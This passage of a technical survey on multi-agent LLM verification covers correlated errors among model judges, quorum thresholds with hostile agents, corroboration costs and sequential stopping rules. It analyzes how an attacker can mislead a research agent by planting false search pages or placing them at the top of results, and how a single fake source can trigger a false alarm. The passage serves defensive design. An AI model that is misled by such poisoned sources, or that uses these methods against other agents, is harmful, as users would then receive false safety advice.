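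A judge may also share the mistakes it should catch. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to grade other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. In the supplement example, an evaluator that had read the operator's six pages might give high marks to a well-argued answer of "safe".

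### The Honest Quorum Problem

In July 2026, He and Yu gave the name "Honest Quorum Problem" to the case where agents follow every rule of a voting procedure and together endorse something false. "Honest" here means only that an agent sends properly signed messages and doesn't tell different agents different things. In their example, several AI reviewers examine the same evidence about a request to give a computer account more access. They all follow the voting protocol but approve a change that breaks a security rule.

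Classical theorems don't cover this, because they assume that participants outside the faulty group judge correctly. Besides e, the allowance for honest agents that endorse the same false claim, He and Yu use a second allowance, u, for honest agents that fail to support a true one because they reject it, abstain or time out. With N agents, of which f may be hostile, a quorum of q has to meet three conditions:

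| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| q > f + e | A false claim can't get enough votes |
| 2q − N > f | Two contradictory claims can't both get enough votes |
| q ≤ N − f − u | A true claim can get enough votes |

If one trusted program takes a single vote from each agent, hostile agents can't vote for both sides, so a yes-or-no question doesn't need the condition on contradictory claims. The other two conditions together require N ≥ 2f + e + u + 1. This is the threshold for a vote with silent pages, plus e for shared mistakes.

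He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven agents, one of them hostile. If the agents are copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, blocking false claims requires a quorum of seven, but a true claim is guaranteed only four votes, so no quorum size works. If the agents are more varied, with e = 2 and u = 1, a quorum of five meets all three conditions.

Adding more copies of a model doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose a shared misconception makes every copy endorse a false claim on 3% of questions. A panel of five copies will then be unanimously wrong at least 3% of the time, and so will a panel of 500. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a true result, because the agents could cast the same votes if the claim were false. The designer needs more than the votes, such as a direct check of the claim or a justified limit on shared mistakes.

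To estimate e, a designer can test the panel on claims already known to be false. This takes many tests, because even if the number of wrong endorsements never exceeds e in 300 tests, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it exceeds e less than about 1% of the time. The estimate is no longer valid once a model or its search tools change. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days.

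An attacker can choose questions on which the panel is unusually weak, or create such questions by planting false pages. If six honest readers and one hostile reader all see the ten recall pages, all six honest readers may endorse "safe". Then f + e is seven, and no quorum drawn from the seven readers is large enough.

### How often models make the same mistake

Research on language models suggests that e is often large, even on questions that nobody has tampered with. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions for HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

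Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel of weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but increase the share that the models have in common.

Copies of one model are even worse. Besides debates, Begin and colleagues simulated prediction markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to the questions about misconceptions. The correlation between any two copies' errors averaged 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of copies increased from five to 40.

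Begin and colleagues trace much of this correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to favor answers people prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. A version with 70 billion parameters showed a similar rise. The questions come from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower on other subjects.

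In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Taken at face value, the average correlation of 0.77 would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

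That probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, which pushes their errors in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who guess randomly close to 50% on every question will have almost perfectly correlated errors, even though they have no information in common.

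### What counts as too much agreement

Any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement independent models would show. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that researchers have often set this baseline too low by ignoring the difficulty of the questions. (This Jo is not the one who co-designed DecentLLMs.)

Suppose half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 50% right. Each model is then right 70% of the time overall. If two such models err independently on each question, both will be wrong on 13% of questions. Multiplying their overall error rates gives only 9%, because it ignores that both models' mistakes are concentrated on the hard questions.

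Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time estimating how hard each question was. The excess agreement between models mostly shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The analysis infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. As they added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right, OpenAI's models began to look correlated. They can't tell whether the leaderboard models err independently or are too alike for the method to detect their correlation. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

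The reason voters agree hardly matters when a designer is deciding how far to trust a majority. Voters that make the same mistake because a question is hard are just as wrong as voters that make it because of their training. Unless the agent can tell in advance which questions are hard, it should base its confidence on the correlation between the voters' errors before any adjustment for difficulty. The adjusted correlation is more useful for choosing the voters, because switching to a different model won't help much if the questions are just hard.

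### What mixing model families gains

Begin and colleagues also compared four families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. By the effective-number formula, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten models from ten different families to about 2.2. With only four families, some of the ten agents would be copies, which lowers the figure to about 2.0.

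Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, worked almost as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Making the models' word choice more random also lowered the correlation, but the most random setting tested on a single model cut accuracy from about 70% to 62%. These gains may be smaller for the best models of late 2026, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

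Mixing model families still helps against faults that affect only one of them, such as a bad software update or an injected instruction that works on one company's model but not on others. To protect against false pages, the designer must also vary what the agents read. Suppose the agent has traced the ten recall pages to their four roots and runs twelve readers, one from each of three model families for each root. The operator's pages can mislead only three readers, so "recalled" wins nine to three. If a bad update also makes every reader from one family answer "safe", the vote ties six to six.

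## What corroboration costs in compute

AI companies charge by the token, so the cost depends mainly on how much text the models read and write. Running twelve readers instead of one therefore doesn't necessarily cost twelve times as much. The waiting time depends on how many steps can run at once.

### Counting the work

An agent that puts k pages into one prompt makes one model call. Reading each page separately takes k calls plus one for the final answer, but the model still processes each page only once. Grouping pages reduces the number of calls. With two pages to a group, as in an example from Xiang and colleagues, ten pages take six calls, five for the groups and one for the final answer.

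ReliabilityRAG also checks every pair of its k answers for contradictions, which takes k(k − 1)/2 checks, and then searches up to 2ᵏ subsets for the largest consistent one. If m agents each read all k pages, they do mk readings. If each agent then sends its answer to all the others, they exchange m(m − 1) messages per round.

| Method | 10 pages | 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 call | 1 call |
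| Separate reading | 11 calls | 21 calls |
| Largest consistent set | 11 calls, 45 checks, 1,024 subsets | 21 calls, 190 checks, about a million subsets |
| Three agents that each read every page | 30 readings, 6 messages a round | 60 readings, 6 messages a round |

The steps with the biggest numbers in the table use the least compute, because a small classifier does the contradiction checks and an ordinary program searches the subsets without calling a model.

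Messages between agents also use few tokens compared with pages, at least in small groups. *When Evidence Shapes Collaboration* (2026) estimates token use by adding up what each agent reads: the question, the evidence and the messages it receives. If the evidence is 25,000 tokens long and each message is 500, seven agents that all write to each other read 175,000 tokens of evidence and 21,000 tokens of messages in one round. The two totals become equal only at 51 agents, and if each agent hears from fewer than 50 neighbors, the message total stays lower at any group size.

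A single agent can waste more tokens than a team by rereading its whole history at every step. If it opens ten pages one at a time, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pages' worth of text. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compared a single agent of this kind with a team whose members received short prompts. The team, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, answered in 7.9 seconds on average. The same model working alone took 21.8 seconds, and a 32-billion-parameter model working alone took 32.9.

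### Measured time and tokens

Shen and colleagues timed ReliabilityRAG with Mistral-7B on one graphics processor. With ten documents, the median time per question was 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 for ordinary retrieval. Reading the documents separately in a batch took 0.27 seconds, the contradiction checks took 0.03, the subset search took less than 0.001, and the final answer took 0.17. With fifty documents and the sampling version, the median was 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25 for ordinary retrieval. The stages they list account for half of the 1.32 seconds, and the rest is probably overhead in their prototype.

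Those times are for a small model reading short search excerpts, so a large model reading whole pages would take much longer. Shen and colleagues suggest giving the separate readings to a smaller, faster model, though they didn't test this and warn that such a model may miss subtle attacks.

Parallel calls still add some delay, because the votes can't be tallied until the slowest call finishes. Patel and colleagues report that five parallel samples took 47% longer than one.

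Systems with several agents usually cost more than a single agent, but the difference varies widely. According to Anthropic figures from June 2025, quoted by the programmer Willison, the company's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. In a system that answers questions about storms, described in *Agents and Tokens* (2026), questions for one specialist agent cost $0.06, while those that needed several specialists or parallel lines of inquiry cost $0.19–0.45. Each extra line of inquiry added about 25 seconds, even though the specialists worked in parallel.

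In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), a team of agents cost twice as much per question as a single agent ($0.0193 against $0.0095) but took only 1.3 times as long. It isn't clear that the team's answers were better. They were longer, and on the 22 questions where the two answers were similar in length, evaluators preferred the team's in 13 cases by one count and 11 by another.

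*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found the opposite pattern on industrial maintenance tasks, where single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. The multi-agent runs took the longest, at 203 seconds on average. The two kinds of run handled different tasks, though, so this doesn't show that adding agents saves tokens.

Hostile agents can also slow a group down. Jo and Park simulated systems in which a leader proposes each answer, and assumed that hostile agents led consecutive rounds. The delay grew with each hostile leader. In Jo and Park's own leaderless system, the evaluators took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile.

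### The price of one query

Suppose an agent runs one search and reads the ten pages about the supplement. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a search at one cent. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, while the small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50. Assume every call includes 500 tokens of question and instructions, each separate reading produces 200 tokens, and a final answer takes 500.

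| Method | Opus 5.5 for everything | Haiku 5.5 reads, Opus 5.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all ten pages | $0.12 | – |
| Separate reading, then a final answer | $0.19 | $0.03 |
| Largest consistent set (six pages), then a final answer | $0.24 | $0.09 |
| Three agents that each read every page separately | $0.55 | $0.08 |

Separate reading costs about 50% more than a shared prompt if Opus does all the work. If Haiku reads the pages, separate reading costs less than a third as much as the shared prompt. A designer would have to test whether Haiku reads the pages well enough.

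If an agent opened the pages one at a time and wrote 200 tokens at each step before the last, the run would cost about $0.63. Caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, cuts this to about $0.21. Reasoning can cost more than reading. If Opus wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the ten separate readings, that would add $0.40. Anthropic halves its token prices for work that can wait, such as a nightly check for new recalls.

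OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a similar range of prices. GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku 5.5, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5.

At these prices, an agent can easily afford far more reading than is useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Having a thousand subagents each read all ten recall pages would cost $200 at Fable's input price of $8 per million tokens, and the answer on six of those pages would still be "safe".

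### When to stop reading

An agent can save compute by reading sources one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose sources err independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the initial chance of a recall is 50%. A source is four times as likely to report a recall if there is one (80%) as if there isn't (20%), so each report of a recall multiplies the odds of one by four, and each report of "safe" divides them by four. After *a* reports of a recall and *b* of "safe", the odds are 4ᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1, so they depend only on the lead, *a* − *b*. A lead of three gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5% confidence.

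An agent that stops at a lead of three uses 4.8 sources on average and is right 64 times out of 65. A simple vote needs eleven sources to be at least as accurate. Each source moves the lead toward the truth by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the agent's final lead, counted in favor of the truth, averages 3 × (64 − 1)/65 = 2.91. Dividing 2.91 by 0.6 gives the average of 4.8 sources.

This is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Wald with establishing that the test is optimal for choosing between two simple hypotheses with one source of information. Optimal here means that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. If sources differ in accuracy, the agent adds up their weights, ln(p/(1 − p)), and stops when the total for one side leads by ln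 64, or 4.16. Two agreeing sources that are each right 90% of the time are enough, because they give odds of 81 to 1.

With more than two possible answers, a smaller lead can be enough. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) multiplies the lead by ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. If the right answer comes up 80% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5%, a lead of two gives odds of at least 256 to 1 for the leading answer over the runner-up. That advantage disappears if an attacker gets all the false sources to give the same wrong answer.

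A stopping rule can also measure which answer a model tends to give, rather than whether that answer is true. *ConSol* (2025) samples one model repeatedly to test whether its most frequent answer really is more frequent than the second. Each vote for the first answer multiplies a running ratio by 1.2, and each vote for the second multiplies it by 0.8. It takes 23 unanimous votes to pass the threshold of 64, because the rule is designed to detect a slight preference.

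Wald's test also needs accurate estimates of how reliable the evidence is. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) used the test to decide when agents should stop debating. In simulations, debates took 2.38 rounds on average instead of a fixed five. With real models, the rule cut the compute used for debates on school math problems by a factor of 3.7, with a small loss of accuracy. On a broad test of knowledge, where the reliability estimates were inaccurate, it increased compute by a factor of 2.1.

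Hostile sources distort these estimates. If a quarter of the sources always lie and the rest are right 80% of the time, the next source is right only 60% of the time. An agent that still stops when one answer leads by three reads 8.1 sources on average and is right 77% of the time, but reports 98.5% confidence.

Stopping early saves money but takes longer, because the agent can't read all the sources at once. It can compromise by reading them in batches of three. If each is right 80% of the time, the first three agree 52% of the time, and the agent can then stop after one batch. With Haiku 5.5, a reading costs about $0.0004, so the agent has little reason to wait for one result before starting the next reading. Early stopping is more useful for expensive steps, such as new searches or checks by a person.

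### An attacker at the top of the results

Wald's test is easy to exploit if the agent reads search results in order. If the operator's pages take the first three places, "safe" leads by three before the agent opens an honest page, so the agent stops, even if the next 97 results all report a recall.

Reading in random order helps when hostile pages are rare. If three of the agent's twenty results are hostile pages that state "safe" and the rest report the recall, the chance that it opens the three hostile ones first is one in 1,140. But if six of the ten pages about the recall are hostile, the chance that the first three it opens are all hostile is one in six.

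The worst-case alternative is to stop once a quorum of f + 1 roots agree. For a yes-or-no question with n = 2f + 1 roots, this always gives the same answer as reading all of them, because the unread roots can't change the majority. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) presents a more general rule for votes among several answers, which stops when the remaining votes can't change the winner.

The table compares these rules for independent roots that are each right 80% of the time. The last column gives how many hostile roots can force a false answer if the agent reads them first.

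| Rule | Average roots read | Right without an attack | Hostile roots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read eleven and count | 11 | 98.8% | 6 |
| Stop when six agree (f = 5) | 7.5 | 98.8% | 6 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 4.8 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Stop when three agree (f = 2) | 3.6 | 94.2% | 3 |

Stopping when six roots agree cuts the reading by about a third and is as reliable as reading all eleven. Wald's rule reduces the reading further, but half as many hostile roots can defeat it. The last rule is less accurate than Wald's because it accepts a claim that three roots support and two deny.

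Counting roots instead of pages also makes the agent read more. With f = 1, the agent needs two roots that agree. If the operator's six pages come first, followed by the two copies of the regulator's notice, the agent doesn't find a second root for the recall until the ninth page, the hospital's. Nine separate readings with Opus 5.5 cost $0.14, while the three that lead Wald's test to the wrong conclusion cost $0.05. Tracing the roots costs extra.

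### What to read next

An agent with compute left can reread a page, open the next search result or look for a source independent of those it has read. These options can be compared by how many bits of information each would add, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose one source has reported a recall, which makes a recall 80% likely and leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that the model misreads a page 5% of the time, and that misreadings are independent. One reading with Opus 5.5 costs $0.016, and we assume that tracing a page's root costs the same. We also assume that the next search result has a one-in-three chance of having a new root and otherwise copies the first page, but that the agent can find a new root with one well-aimed search, such as a query for the regulator's recall list.

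| Next step | Cost | Expected information | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same page again | $0.016 | 0.035 bits | 2.2 |
| Open and trace the next result | $0.032 | 0.084 bits | 2.6 |
| Search for a new root, then read and trace it | $0.042 | 0.182 bits | 4.3 |

The new root takes the most compute but still yields the most information per unit of compute. Further readings of the same page can add at most 0.072 bits in total, however many there are.

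The order changes if reading takes very little compute. With Haiku 5.5, one search uses as much compute as 25 readings, so the agent should read all the results it already has before it searches again. If two or three searches fail to find a new root, rereading with Opus is also a better use of compute than another search, until further rereading adds nothing.

### Spending more where errors cost more

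Another check is worth running if it reduces the expected cost of an error by more than the check costs. Raising the required lead from three to four cuts the chance of an error from 1.5% to 0.4% and takes 1.8 more roots on average. At $0.042 per root, that adds about seven cents, so the higher lead is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $6.50.

Each increase of one in the lead makes an error about four times less likely and costs roughly the same amount, so the required lead should rise by one whenever the cost of an error quadruples. An error that would cost $10 justifies a lead of four, and one that would cost $10,000 justifies a lead of nine. Reaching a lead of nine takes about fifteen roots and costs only about 63 cents, but it is difficult to find fifteen roots that are independent.

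Longer reports need more checking because each claim adds a chance of error. If an agent accepts each of 100 claims at a lead of three, the chance that all of them are right is 21%. A lead of six raises this to 98% and roughly doubles the number of sources. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a similar rule, drawing answers to each step until one is far enough ahead. It finds that the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A research agent can save money by requiring a larger lead only for the claims that its conclusion depends on.

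Patel and colleagues instead vary the number of samples, taking three for simple tasks, five by default, and nine or thirteen when the stakes are high. Their system also adds samples when a vote is contested, which happened in about 11% of cases and raised costs by about 18%. If each of the five agents had erred independently 5% of the time, as the paper assumes, two or more would have erred in only about 2% of cases. The 11% figure suggests either that mistakes cluster on hard tasks, where more samples help less, or that the program sometimes treated equivalent answers as different.

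### When to give no answer

A stopping rule needs a compute limit, because evenly divided sources can keep the lead small for a long time. An agent that requires a lead of three but reads at most seven sources will reach no decision 11% of the time, even if every source is independent and 80% accurate. Patel and colleagues' system picks the largest group of answers when it reaches its limit of thirteen samples, however small that group is. That suits a process that must produce some output, but not one that decides whether a product is dangerous.

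Whether an agent should abstain depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that telling a user a recalled supplement is safe costs $1,000 in harm, and telling the user to stop taking a safe one costs $20. Saying "I can't tell" costs $100 on average if the supplement has been recalled, because some users will keep taking it, and $5 if it hasn't.

The choice with the lowest expected loss then depends on the probability of a recall. The agent should say "safe" only if that probability is below about 0.6%, and "I can't tell" if it is between 0.6% and 13%. Above 13%, it should advise the user to stop, while making clear that the recall is unconfirmed. If each source is right 80% of the time, the agent should say "safe" only when sources reporting no recall outnumber those reporting one by at least four, but it should advise the user to stop even when the sources are evenly split.

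This rule makes false reassurance hard to arrange. If three honest roots report the recall, the operator would need seven convincing roots to get the answer "safe". But the same rule makes it easy to cause a false alarm. If two honest roots report that a rival's supplement is safe, the probability of a recall is about 6% and the agent answers "I can't tell". A competitor then needs only one fake root reporting a recall to raise the probability to 20% and make the agent advise users to stop taking the supplement.
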